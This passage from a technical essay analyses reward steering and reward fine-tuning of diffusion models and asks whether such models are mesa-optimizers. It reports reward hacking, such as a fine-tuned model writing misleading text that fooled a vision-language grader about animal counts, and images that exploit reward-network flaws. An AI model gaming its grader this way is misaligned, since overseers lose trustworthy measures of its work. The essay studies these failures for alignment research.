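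Drawing more completions to estimate V helps little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k completions instead of one can move the final samples by at most a multiple of √(log k). Their remedy, reward damping, divides the reward's weight by a factor that depends on the noise level. In the N(0, 1) example, this factor is 1 + σ²/(1 + σ²), which removes the error. For photographs, nobody knows the right variance to put in the formula, so it has to be tuned.

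Damping was tested on FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was blueness, ordinary steering produced flat blue pictures in which an artist and her candles had vanished. Damped steering kept the artist and the warm candlelight in a picture that was still very blue. Steering toward brightness in one corner removed a welder from the scene, but he remained when the steering was damped. Each comparison used the same reward with and without damping, so the failures can't be explained only by the reward ignoring artists and welders. The evidence is a small set of pictures, though, and damping also weakens the steering overall, which may account for some of the improvement.

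### Rewards where there are no data

The reward also has to score denoised estimates that fall where there are no data. Suppose we want the two-point model to return +1 nine times as often as −1. Only the reward's values at −1 and +1 matter for this target, and they must differ by β log 9. A straight line through these two values and a step between them at 0.5 both meet this condition, and exact steering is the same for both.

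However, the shortcut depends on the slope of the reward at the denoised estimate, which lies between the two points. When the reward is the straight line, the shortcut's push toward +1 at x = 0 is 37% too strong at every noise level. When the reward is the step, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the shortcut does nothing and each point still gets half the samples. For images, the denoised estimate is a blurry average of many pictures, a kind of image that a reward network may never have seen in training.

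Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the general version of the step example. For two equally common, symmetric clusters and a flat penalty R on the wrong one, the target puts a share 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)) of samples in the right cluster. Gradient steering leaves that share at one half however large R is, even with many completions per step. Their further argument, that gradient steering can't select distant clusters at all because a completion drawn from a noisy point usually lands in the nearest cluster, is too strong as a general claim. At high noise the completions reach every cluster, and the straight-line reward does favor +1. Still, the problem also arises with smooth rewards. On a checkerboard pattern with a bump-shaped reward, the variances in the two directions add up to 0.46 for correct samples. For steered samples, they added up to 1.93 with one completion and 1.40 with eight, because many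 samples stayed on squares far from the bump.

Real images behave similarly. A gradient like *RadAG*'s can alter what is already in the picture, but the starting noise determines much of the layout. *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025) steered the reconstruction of faces and found that the reward changed wrinkles and texture but not facial structure.

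### Resampling partial samples

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the reward to choose among partly denoised images. It keeps a population of them, known as particles, and alternates between denoising and selection:

1. Denoise every particle for a few steps.
2. Estimate the reward r̂ that each one will eventually earn, usually from its denoised estimate.
3. Weight each particle by exp((r̂ now − r̂ at the last selection)/β).
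4. Draw a new population from the old one, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.

Selection copies promising particles and removes poor ones. If r̂ starts at zero and the last selection uses the true reward, the weights along any path multiply to exp(r(x0)/β), because the intermediate estimates cancel. Feynman-Kac steering, introduced in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025), also allows other weights. *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion* (2026) explains that their product only has to match the factor in the target. That paper selects particles every four steps and estimates r̂ by completing each particle several times and taking the logarithm of the average exponential reward, which directly estimates V.

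Many versions also steer the particles by the reward gradient between selections. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) stresses that this steering does not generally produce the tilted densities, so the weights must correct for it with an extra factor, the probability of each step without steering divided by its probability with steering. A method called DAS also phases in the reward gradually from zero. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that its weighted samples converge to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

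In practice the number of particles is small. After a few rounds of selection, all the remaining particles can descend from a single one, and then the finished images resemble one another. Wen and colleagues add that more particles cannot repair errors in the network. The usual weights are correct only if the scores learned at different noise levels are consistent with one another, as they would be in a real diffusion process. On a 64-dimensional mixture of six Gaussians with an imperfect model, 2,048 particles still ended in the wrong clusters.

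Jain and colleagues compared the methods on an unconditional CIFAR-10 model. The reward was a classifier's log-probability for the target class, and each method had a million denoiser calls. The held-out measures were the diversity of the samples and their distance from real images of the class, computed with a version of the Fréchet inception distance that has a smaller scale than the usual one.

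| Method | Average reward | Distance from real images | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steering | −0.002 | 0.486 | 0.551 |
| Resampling | −0.102 | 0.313 | 0.487 |
| Resampling with gradients | −0.046 | 0.487 | 0.469 |
| DAS | −0.584 | 0.241 | 0.530 |
| Tree sampling | −0.305 | 0.195 | 0.542 |

Gradient steering had the highest reward, an average classifier confidence of about 99.8%, but its images were practically tied for the least realistic. The classifier is right only about 85% of the time, so a faithful sample should include images it classifies with low confidence. The two methods with the lowest rewards came closest to the real images, and ranking all the samplers by reward would nearly reverse their ranking by realism.

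Higher rewards can also reflect real improvement. In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) prompted FLUX to generate images with a given number of objects, using one counting network as the reward and another as a check. Their own method uses half its computation to find good starting noise before resampling.

| Measure | Gradient steering | Resampling with gradients | Ψ-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
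| Counting loss, steered network | 14.19 | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| Average miscount, held-out network | 15.7 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Exactly right, held-out network | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| ImageReward | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain remains when the held-out network does the counting. The counting loss is at most half an object below the plain miscount, so Ψ-Sampler's average miscount is at most 1.4 objects when measured with the network that supplied the reward, about half the miscount measured with the held-out network. Some of the apparent accuracy is therefore probably specific to the reward network. The comparison is also unfair to gradient steering, which followed a single image for 50 steps while the other methods made 1,000 denoiser calls.

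Yoon and colleagues choose the starting noise by its denoised estimate. They use models distilled to generate in few steps, whose estimates are much clearer from the start than those Jain and colleagues found to be essentially random at high noise.

Resampling looks more like optimization than steering does, because the program scores several candidates and keeps the better ones. But it is designed to sample from a target distribution, so with unlimited candidates and exact weights, its average reward would converge to that distribution's average rather than keep rising.

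### Choosing among finished samples

The simplest method, best-of-n, generates n samples with ordinary denoising and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no gradient and no estimate of V, and the reward network scores only finished images.

In the N(0, 1) example, the best of eight samples has a mean of 1.42 and a variance of 0.37. Its average reward is −1.43 and its divergence from the data is 1.20, so it scores −2.63 on the objective, almost as well as exact steering at −2.60 and better than either version of the shortcut. Best-of-n also solves the problem of the two equal clusters, ending in the right one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. But it uses only the order of the rewards, so the right n depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty R equals β, the target puts 73% of samples in the right cluster, while the best of two puts 75% there and the best of four puts 94%.

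Dai and Du describe selection, search and refinement as different procedures for minimizing an energy that scores possible answers. If that energy combines the data and the reward, best-of-n doesn't quite minimize it. In the Gaussian example, the combined energy x²/2 + (x − 3)²/2 has its minimum at 1.5, but the selected sample approaches 3 as n grows. Best-of-n is an optimizer, but its objective is the reward alone, and the density affects only which candidates it chooses from.

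Best-of-n is a clean test of the reward, since every candidate is an ordinary output of the model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) ran best-of-n with several rewards on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts. Each search used 2,880 denoiser calls, compared with 30 for an ordinary image. The paper then scored the images each reward selected on all the measures. CLIPScore rates how well a picture matches its prompt, and the last column is a grade from a language model.

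| Reward used to select | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by each reward gave the highest score on that reward. Selecting by aesthetic score gave the worst match to the prompt, and selecting by prompt match gave the lowest aesthetic scores. Steering errors and misleading gradients can't explain this trade-off, because best-of-n involves neither. The aesthetic score doesn't take the prompt into account, so even accurate selection by it sacrifices prompt match. The combined reward did best on the language model's grade, which none of the selections used. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025)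 describes the same trade-off in a different type of image generator, so it isn't unique to denoising.

Choosing among ordinary samples from the model limits the damage the reward can do. With 96 pictures to choose from, the winner is at worst an unusual picture that the model would produce about once in a hundred tries without the reward. The limit weakens as the number of candidates grows, but a picture that the model almost never produces is still very unlikely to be among them.

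### Searching a tree of denoising steps

Jain and colleagues combine looking ahead with selection. Their method treats denoising as a tree whose nodes are noisy images and whose branches are possible next steps. The program moves down the tree from pure noise, adds a new branch, completes the image and scores it. It then uses the recursion for V to pass the score back up the tree, correcting the estimates for the noisy images above. Later runs reuse the tree and its estimates.

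The same tree can be used for sampling or search. Tree sampling picks each branch with probability proportional to its estimated exp(V), and the distribution of its samples approaches the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows. Its samples had the lowest distance from real images in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Tree search follows the branch with the highest sum of value and a bonus for rarely tried branches. On DrawBench prompts with ImageReward as the reward, it matched best-of-n with as little as one-fifth of the computation.

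A second experiment used the names of 45 animals as prompts and the aesthetic score as the reward. The researchers kept the highest-scoring picture from each method. Resampling scored higher than tree search at every budget, but its pictures were visibly over-optimized on all the prompts, while those from tree search still showed the animals. Jain and colleagues suggest that tree search avoids this problem because V averages over many completions, so a rare picture with an extreme score adds little to the average. They don't test this hypothesis separately.

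Tree search fits the idea of an optimizer better than anything else in this field, because it represents its objective explicitly, generates candidates, compares them and stores the results. But hand-written code around the denoiser does all of this, as in the chess programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, and adding a reward doesn't change the denoiser's weights.

### Gradients that fool the reward network

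A tiny, deliberate change to the pixels can make an image classifier give the wrong label with high confidence. Researchers find such changes by following the classifier's gradient. A reward network is built in much the same way, and gradient steering follows that network's gradient at every step.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows the effect in a method that adjusts the starting noise by gradient ascent on PickScore, another predictor of human preference. Over 30 steps, the score rose while unnatural noise patterns spread through the finely textured parts of the picture. The method included a penalty to keep the noise looking random, but the patterns appeared anyway. The paper attributes them to reward networks' excessive sensitivity to fine detail. In the face reconstructions, strong steering likewise introduced artifacts and often worsened the match to the true photograph. *Reward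 Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same comparison to adversarial attacks for models trained on a reward.

Unlike the blueness reward, PickScore is wrong about these pictures, because it predicts that people will like them more when they would not. This failure also differs from the overstated push in the Gaussian example, because a more accurate V would not correct the reward network's score for a finished image.

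Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution would still help. A mistake that raises a picture's reward by 5β multiplies its density by about 148. A noise pattern that hardly ever occurs in the data can be improbable by a far larger factor, so an exact sampler would seldom produce it. Gradient ascent on the starting noise has no such safeguard by default. *MIRA* (2025) adds one by penalizing an estimate of how far the output has drifted from the model's own distribution. Human judges preferred its pictures in 80.3% of direct comparisons with methods such as the one that produced the noise patterns. Human judges are a better check than a second reward network, which might make the same mistakes as the first.

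Gradient ascent on the starting noise is optimization, because it improves one candidate step by step according to an explicit score. But the optimizer is the loop that adjusts the noise, and the score comes from the reward network. The denoiser only converts each version of the noise into an image.

### Planning by denoising

Diffusion planners apply these methods to behavior, where the word "objective" is more natural. Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) denoises an entire plan, which is a table of the state and action at each future time step. Its network trains on recorded trajectories. To act, the planner denoises all the time steps together, so the end of the plan can affect the beginning.

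The denoiser on its own imitates the recorded behavior. To get better plans, Diffuser uses a separately trained network J that predicts a plan's return, which is its total reward. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) describes how each denoising step also moves the plan along the gradient of J, multiplied by a guidance coefficient. This is gradient steering with the return as the reward. When J is trained on noisy plans, it predicts their average return. This avoids scoring a blurred plan, but the average return still isn't V.

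In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which parts of such planners matter. The alternatives to return gradients included generating 50 unguided plans and using a learned critic to pick the best, and classifier-free guidance, in which the denoiser takes the desired return as an input. The table gives average scores in simulation, where higher is better. For the first three sets of tasks, each method's score is from its best planning interval.

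| Tasks | Select among unguided plans | Return gradient | Return as an input | One unguided plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (finding a path) | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze (walking through a maze) | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 69.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 |

Planners are scored on the return they achieve in the simulator, so exploiting errors in their own critic doesn't raise their score. Selection scored higher than the return gradient on all four sets of tasks. On the kitchen tasks, the gradient scored slightly lower than a single unguided plan.

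Lu and colleagues explain the pattern by the quality of the recorded behavior. The maze data contain many nearly optimal trajectories, so 50 plans that imitate them are likely to include a good one. Most kitchen trajectories are mediocre, which leaves selection with few good plans to choose from. Conditioning the denoiser on a high return worked better there. The experiments don't show whether gradient-guided plans fail because the guidance is too strong or because they exploit errors in J, since that would require comparing predicted with actual returns. The design also favors selection somewhat, because the researchers first searched for the best overall planner, which used selection, and then swapped in the other methods one at a time. They did tune the guidance strength for each task, but selection generates 49 additional plans for every decision.

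With selection, the complete planner is an optimizer because it generates candidate plans and keeps the one its critic scores highest. The critic is a learned network, so the objective comes partly from training, although programmers chose what the critic predicts and wrote the loop that calls it. The denoiser generates plans that resemble the recorded ones. If those came from agents trying to reach a goal, the denoiser's plans will tend to reach goals too, whether or not it compares alternatives internally.

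The division is less clear when the return is supplied as an input, because no critic or reward gradient takes part in sampling. The denoiser has learned by imitation what plans with high returns look like, and the user asks for one. But Lu and colleagues found that always asking for the highest return in the data could produce unrealistic or unstable plans, so they tuned the requested return for each task. A planner that searched for the best achievable return would not need this tuning.

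## Does training on a reward put an objective into the denoiser?

Practitioners can also use a reward to fine-tune the denoiser's weights. They discard the reward after training, and the sampler then runs as usual. Any lasting preference for high-reward images must therefore be in the weights, so a learned objective is more plausible in a fine-tuned denoiser than in one trained only to remove noise.

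Training on a reward can have a large effect on the weights. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with gradient steering on the prompt "wolf", using a predictor of aesthetic scores as the reward for both. Steering raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image. The fine-tuned model scored 6.63 and took four seconds per image, as long as the original model took.

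### Denoising steps as actions

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), introduced by Black and colleagues, treats sampling as a sequence of decisions, one per denoising step. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image x, and the action is the next, less noisy image. With the reverse SDE, the policy is a Gaussian with mean x + v·s and variance v. DDPO assigns a reward only to the finished image.

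Training repeats three operations:

1. Generate a batch of images and keep every noisy image along the way.
2. Score the finished images and compare each score with the average for its prompt.
3. Adjust the weights so that the steps behind above-average images become more likely and the steps behind below-average images become less likely.

In the third operation, when a step adds the noise √v·z, the gradient of the step's log-probability with respect to the score s is √v·z. Training on an image with above-average reward therefore moves the network's score at each visited x toward the noise added there, and training on one with below-average reward moves it away. A single update mostly reflects the random noise, but averaged over many images, the updates point along the gradient of the expected reward.

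DDPO needs only the value of the reward, not its gradient, so the reward can be something like the size of a JPEG file. When Black and colleagues rewarded small files, Stable Diffusion learned to leave out backgrounds and smooth whatever remained.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) extended the approach to flow models. These normally sample with an ODE, which offers no alternative actions to compare, so the paper converts it to an SDE with the same distribution at every noise level. The method generates a group of images for each prompt, then normalizes each image's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, color and position of objects. Using 10 denoising steps per image during training, instead of the usual 40, made it more than four times as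 fast without lowering the final reward.

### Passing the gradient through the sampler

If the reward is differentiable, training can use its gradient directly. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced this approach as DRaFT. A sampling run is a chain of differentiable functions: 50 denoiser calls, a decoder that produces the picture, and the reward network. DRaFT works backward through the chain to find how each weight affects the reward, then changes the weights to increase the reward. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) describes a variant, DRaFT-K, that follows the gradient through only the last K steps to save computation.

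According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning did. But DRaFT optimizes only the reward, so a model that fully maximized it would return only the highest-scoring image for each prompt.

### A value gradient in the weights

To prevent this collapse, many methods add a penalty for moving away from the original model. At each step, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new Gaussian and the old one. If u is the new score and s the old one, the two Gaussians have the same variance v, and the divergence is

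½v‖u − s‖²

Training then maximizes the average of r/β minus the sum of these penalties. The best u follows from the value V, which measures how promising a noisy image is. A good next step should have a high V without straying far from the old Gaussian. The best compromise is the old Gaussian multiplied by exp(V), just as the reward-tilted distribution is the old density multiplied by exp(r/β). Over a small step, V is nearly linear, and multiplying a Gaussian of variance v by exp(g·x) moves its mean by v·g. The mean therefore moves by v·∇V, and

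ideal fine-tuned score = old score + ∇V

Training builds the exact steering term from the previous section into the network. By Tweedie's formula, this changes the denoiser's output by σ²∇V. For N(0, 1) data and the reward −(x − 3)²/2 with β = 1, the old denoiser is x/(1 + σ²) and the ideal new one is (x + 3σ²)/(1 + 2σ²). At x = 0 and σ = 1, the output changes from 0 to 1. The sampler no longer has to estimate V, so it avoids the overshoot that gradient steering produced in this example.

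Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, found that the penalized optimum is exactly the reward-tilted distribution when the finished image is independent of the starting noise, a condition earlier work had missed. The condition matters because the penalty applies to the steps but not to the starting noise, so training cannot make promising starts more common. Under the probability flow ODE, the starting noise determines the image, so the reward cannot influence it. The reverse SDE adds enough noise along the way to make the image independent of the start. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with this amount of noise also gives a score that works in other samplers, including the ODE.

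Their training method, adjoint matching, trains the model to fit the formula directly. The program generates images with the current model, computes the reward's gradient at each finished image, and carries it back through the derivatives of the original model's steps. An ordinary regression then fits the difference between the new and old scores to this gradient. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the carried-back vector is not, in general, the true gradient of the training objective. It leaves out the terms that take the most computation, but the optimum stays the same because those terms average to zero there.

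Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained a text-to-image model on ImageReward and tested it with CLIPScore and HPSv2, another predictor of human preference. The results below use the ODE sampler.

| Fine-tuning | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint matching, weaker reward | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
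| Adjoint matching, stronger reward | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

Both methods improved the two held-out scores, and adjoint matching kept more variety. Some loss of variety is expected even when training works correctly, because the reward-tilted distribution is usually narrower than the original, as in the Gaussian example.

### Higher scores, worse pictures

Fine-tuning can exploit a reward further than steering can, because errors accumulate in the weights over thousands of updates. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a diffusion model to draw a requested number of animals. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The diffusion model began adding writing that misled LLaVA about the count. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The researchers give this as an example and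 don't report how often it happened. When they rewarded large files instead, the pictures eventually became pure noise.

They also trained one model on ImageReward with four prompts and scored its images with the aesthetic predictor. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations. In their main experiments, they avoided such damage by choosing the last version of each model whose images still looked good.

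Flow models fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues' model reached 95% on GenEval both with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, its image-quality score on a separate set of prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and its ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, these scores were 4.01 and 1.03. When PickScore was the reward, image quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures.

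The reward networks account for much of this. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which only one picture had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. Counting ties as half, ImageReward scored the intact picture higher in 68% of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. The researchers fine-tuned an autoregressive image generator rather than a diffusion model, and it too learned to produce defects that the rewards did not penalize. Over-optimization in training is therefore not specific to denoising.

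In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, these are failures of outer alignment. The reward is part of the base objective, and the networks did well on it. The misspelled turtles show that training exploited a flaw in the grader, but they don't show that the denoiser has some other goal.

### How far the remedies work

A drawback of the KL penalty is that it keeps the model close to the original, which may be bad at the task. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) measured this trade-off by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Training did not use HPSv3, a predictor of human preference.

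| Fine-tuning | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalty prevented the damage but lowered the GenEval score by 13 points. With text accuracy as the reward, it lowered the score by only 6 points. Liu and colleagues had matched the unpenalized score, but they say this takes longer training, which probably explains most of the disagreement. *iADD* (2026) also found that a KL penalty made a model more robust to over-optimization but limited its performance.

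GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the trained reward ranks much higher than two other reward networks do. It also gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group, and periodically replaces the original model in the penalty with the current one. This replacement weakens the safeguard. If the penalty applied to every image, two completed rounds would multiply the original density by exp(2r/β), the same as halving the temperature.

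GARDO's HPSv3 score stayed below the original model's on this task. On the text task, its score was slightly above the original's after 600 steps, at 9.75, but fell to 9.51 by step 1,400 as text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96. GARDO therefore slows over-optimization but doesn't stop it. Its diversity figure should also be read with some caution, because the method rewards much the same quantity that the researchers measured.

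Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, identify another weakness of the usual penalty. It compares the new and old networks at each step, so it can penalize a change that does not affect the distribution of finished images. They add a reward that depends on the other images in the group, so that an image scores lower if the model is already making too many like it. At the same task reward, this increased diversity by up to 29% over models with the usual penalty.

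Adjusting the penalty's strength during training also helps. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), an adaptive penalty kept rewards high and led to fewer blank white backgrounds. Still, *PAST* (2026) describes over-optimization in reward-trained diffusion models as unresolved.

### Two readings of the same weights

The formula for the ideal score can be read to mean that the reward has become a learned objective. The fine-tuned network moves each noisy image toward higher V, even for prompts and images it wasn't trained on. Alternatively, the network may have learned a policy that responds to noisy images in ways the reward reinforced, without internally representing the reward or evaluating images.

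The two-point data set shows how little the network might need. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the model return +1 nine times as often as −1. The original denoiser is tanh(x/σ²), and the ideal fine-tuned one is

tanh(x/σ² + 1.10)

The number 1.10 is half of log 9, the difference in r/β between the two points. So the weights reflect the reward exactly, and the two denoisers differ by σ²∇V at every x. But the new network just adds a constant and applies the same function as before, without computing r or V.

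The constant doesn't have to come from a reward. A denoiser trained in the ordinary way on data with nine times as many +1s would contain the same 1.10, which would reflect the frequencies in that data. More generally, the ideal fine-tuned network is the perfect denoiser for the reward-tilted distribution, whatever process produced it. Some fine-tuning methods make this nearly explicit. The one that Passaro and colleagues build on trains the model on its own images with the usual denoising loss, weighting each image by how far its reward is above or below average.

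The final network also doesn't determine which reward shaped it. Fine-tuning a model of N(0, 1) on a reward that peaks at 3 can produce the same denoiser, the one for N(1.5, 0.5), as fine-tuning a model of N(3, 1) on −x²/2, which peaks at 0. An observer with both the old and the new network could recover V up to a constant by integrating the difference between their scores along a path. If "the weights contain the reward" means only that this calculation is possible, then any two denoisers with the same noising process contain a reward relative to each other.

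The misleading writing fits both readings. A network that represented the goal "get LLaVA to report six animals" might write the number, but DDPO would also produce writing in a network that had no such representation. Some early images would contain letter-like marks by chance, and if LLaVA's descriptions of them scored above average, the updates would make such marks more likely.

### Telling them apart

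One possible experiment is to change which feature is rewarded after training. The sampler no longer calls the reward network by then, so replacing that network would have no effect under either reading, and the denoiser would have to receive the rule as an input. For example, each training prompt could state which feature earns points, and the test prompts could state a rule that never appeared in training. A network that evaluates images against the stated rule should adapt, while one that has only learned a response to each familiar rule should not. Success would not be conclusive, because an ordinary text-conditioned model can also handle new combinations of familiar words.

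Existing tests of generalization give weak evidence of this kind. He et al. trained a model to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten and eleven. Its accuracy was 77% on the trained task, 38% for ten objects and 18% for eleven. The original model scored 1% on both ten and eleven, so training taught the model something broader than a list of nine responses. The steep decline suggests a skill that extends partway beyond its training, though a network that represented the right goal might also struggle to draw eleven objects.

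*DeRaDiff* (2026) comes closer to changing the reward itself, by changing its strength. It adjusts a fine-tuned model during denoising to approximate one retrained with a different KL penalty. It undid part of the damage in three versions of the image generator SDXL with mild, moderate and severe over-optimization, and most in the severe case. The outputs of reward-trained models therefore contain enough information to reduce the reward's influence. Both readings predict this, because halving the reward in the two-point model only means replacing 1.10 with 0.55, which requires no representation of V.

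A more direct approach is to look for V inside the network. Researchers could train a small model, called a probe, to predict the final reward from the denoiser's internal activity on a noisy image. They would need the original denoiser as a control, because activity that describes the picture's content may predict its reward even in a denoiser that was never trained on that reward. They would then alter the activity that the probe uses. If the network uses an internal estimate of V to determine its output, raising or lowering that estimate should change which images it tends to produce across many prompts and noise levels, while leaving its ability to remove noise intact. The network that computes tanh(x/σ² + 1.10) contains no such estimate. Changing the constant would change its preference, but it would have the same effect in a denoiser that had learned the constant from unequal data.

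## Does a diffusion model meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a system that searches a space of candidates, favors those that score well, represents its objective explicitly, and acquired its search through training. The answer for a diffusion model depends on whether the term means one pass of the denoiser, the denoiser with its sampler, or the whole system with a reward.

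| | One denoiser pass | Denoiser and sampler | With selection by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches among candidates | unknown | follows a single path | yes |
| Favors those that score well | unknown | not in ordinary sampling | yes |
| Has an explicit objective | unknown | only if the network outputs an energy | yes |
| Learned the search | yes, if there is one | no | no |

The last column covers best-of-n, resampling and tree search. Steering by a reward gradient falls between the last two columns, because it uses an explicit reward but follows a single path.

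### Does a single path count as a search?

A diffusion sampler can't be ruled out as an optimizer just because it never compares two images. It computes one image at each noise level and discards the previous one, but gradient descent also keeps only one candidate at a time. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights and improve them with respect to an objective, so their definition can't require several candidates side by side.

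The best argument for calling the sampler an optimizer is that it searches the space of images, and each step of the probability flow ODE moves downhill on the current energy. Some newer models fit the definition even better. IRED, for example, outputs an explicit energy and keeps a step only if the energy falls.

Ordinary sampling from a diffusion model doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't favor low energy. Gradient descent counts as a search for low loss because it reduces the loss from good and bad starting points alike. By contrast, when the data are standard normal, the probability flow ODE takes a starting point two standard deviations from the mean to a sample that is also two standard deviations from the mean, and so has high energy. The sampler also never computes an energy, so it has no explicit objective.

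### A search that people wrote

Even a sampler that minimized a learned energy would fail the last part of the definition, because programmers wrote its loop. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimization, in which the learned part supplies only the objective. They suggest it as a way to make mesa-optimizers less likely, since learning its own search helps a network less when the surrounding program already does one. They describe Universal Planning Networks, which are learned planners with gradient descent built in, as learned systems that perform optimization, but distinguish them from a hypothetical version that would also learn the optimization steps.

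*Risks from Learned Optimization* is not entirely strict in its use of "mesa-objective". It later says that hard-coding a search may let programmers specify or train the mesa-objective directly, which applies the term to the objective of a hand-written search. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why a mesa-optimizer's algorithm has to be learned and not just its objective. The reply was that hard-coding the algorithm gives programmers more access to the objective. They can train it toward a chosen goal or restrict its form, whereas in a fully learned optimizer they may not know which weights represent it.

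By this reasoning, a model like IRED has part of the inner alignment problem. Its programmers can locate the energy function and evaluate it for any answer, but the energy can still be wrong for unfamiliar inputs, as Hubinger and colleagues warn about learned objectives. IRED sometimes gives an invalid Sudoku board a lower energy than the solution. Someone worried mainly about learned objectives could reasonably extend the term "mesa-optimizer" to such systems, but the definition as written excludes them because their optimization procedure is hand-written and only the energy function is learned.

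Counting the sampler as part of the model doesn't change this. Hubinger has explained online that the name "inner optimizer" misled readers into thinking of separate subsystems, and that in the paper, the optimizer is the whole learned algorithm. In a diffusion model, that algorithm is the denoiser.

### Would training favor search inside the denoiser?

The denoising loss rewards accurate estimates, however the network computes them. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when internal search would help. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options. Suppose that there are N kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy, and that training has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself uses up f(x) of them. The rest must cover all N tasks, so each task receives

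(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, if f(x) = 10x, this equals P/N + x(1 − 10/N). Internal search then helps only when N is above 10, so more varied tasks favor search.

A denoiser for puzzles or plans is more likely to be a mesa-optimizer than one for photographs. Photographs have edges, textures and shapes in common, so fixed rules for recognizing these features may be enough to remove much of the noise from a new photograph. But at moderate noise, a perfect Sudoku denoiser outputs an average of the valid boards that could have produced the noisy one, and finding those boards may take something like a search.

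Other features of diffusion models make internal search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely when a network has memory, because it can save intermediate results, and less likely when its running time is limited. A standard denoiser has a fixed number of layers and carries only the noisy image from one call to the next. One of the paper's authors has suggested online that larger networks may favor mesa-optimizers because these are simple, compressed policies. A commenter objected that search algorithms are simple because they loop, and that a feed-forward network has to learn each pass separately, in different weights.

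The sampler provides a loop, since it applies the same weights at every step. But ordinary training scores each call to the denoiser separately, so it does not reward using one call to prepare for the next. Fine-tuning on a reward for the finished image can, because every call affects that reward. If a learned search over many denoising steps ever develops, it is more likely to do so during this kind of fine-tuning.

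### Mesa-optimization inside transformers

The best-known evidence that training can produce an optimizer inside a network comes from transformers, the architecture of most language models. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. In the simplest task, a matrix turns each item into the next, and the matrix changes from one sequence to another. The network therefore has to work out the matrix from the items it has already received. The researchers proposed that it does so by minimizing

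L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_(k+1) − Φ s_k‖², summed over the pairs received so far

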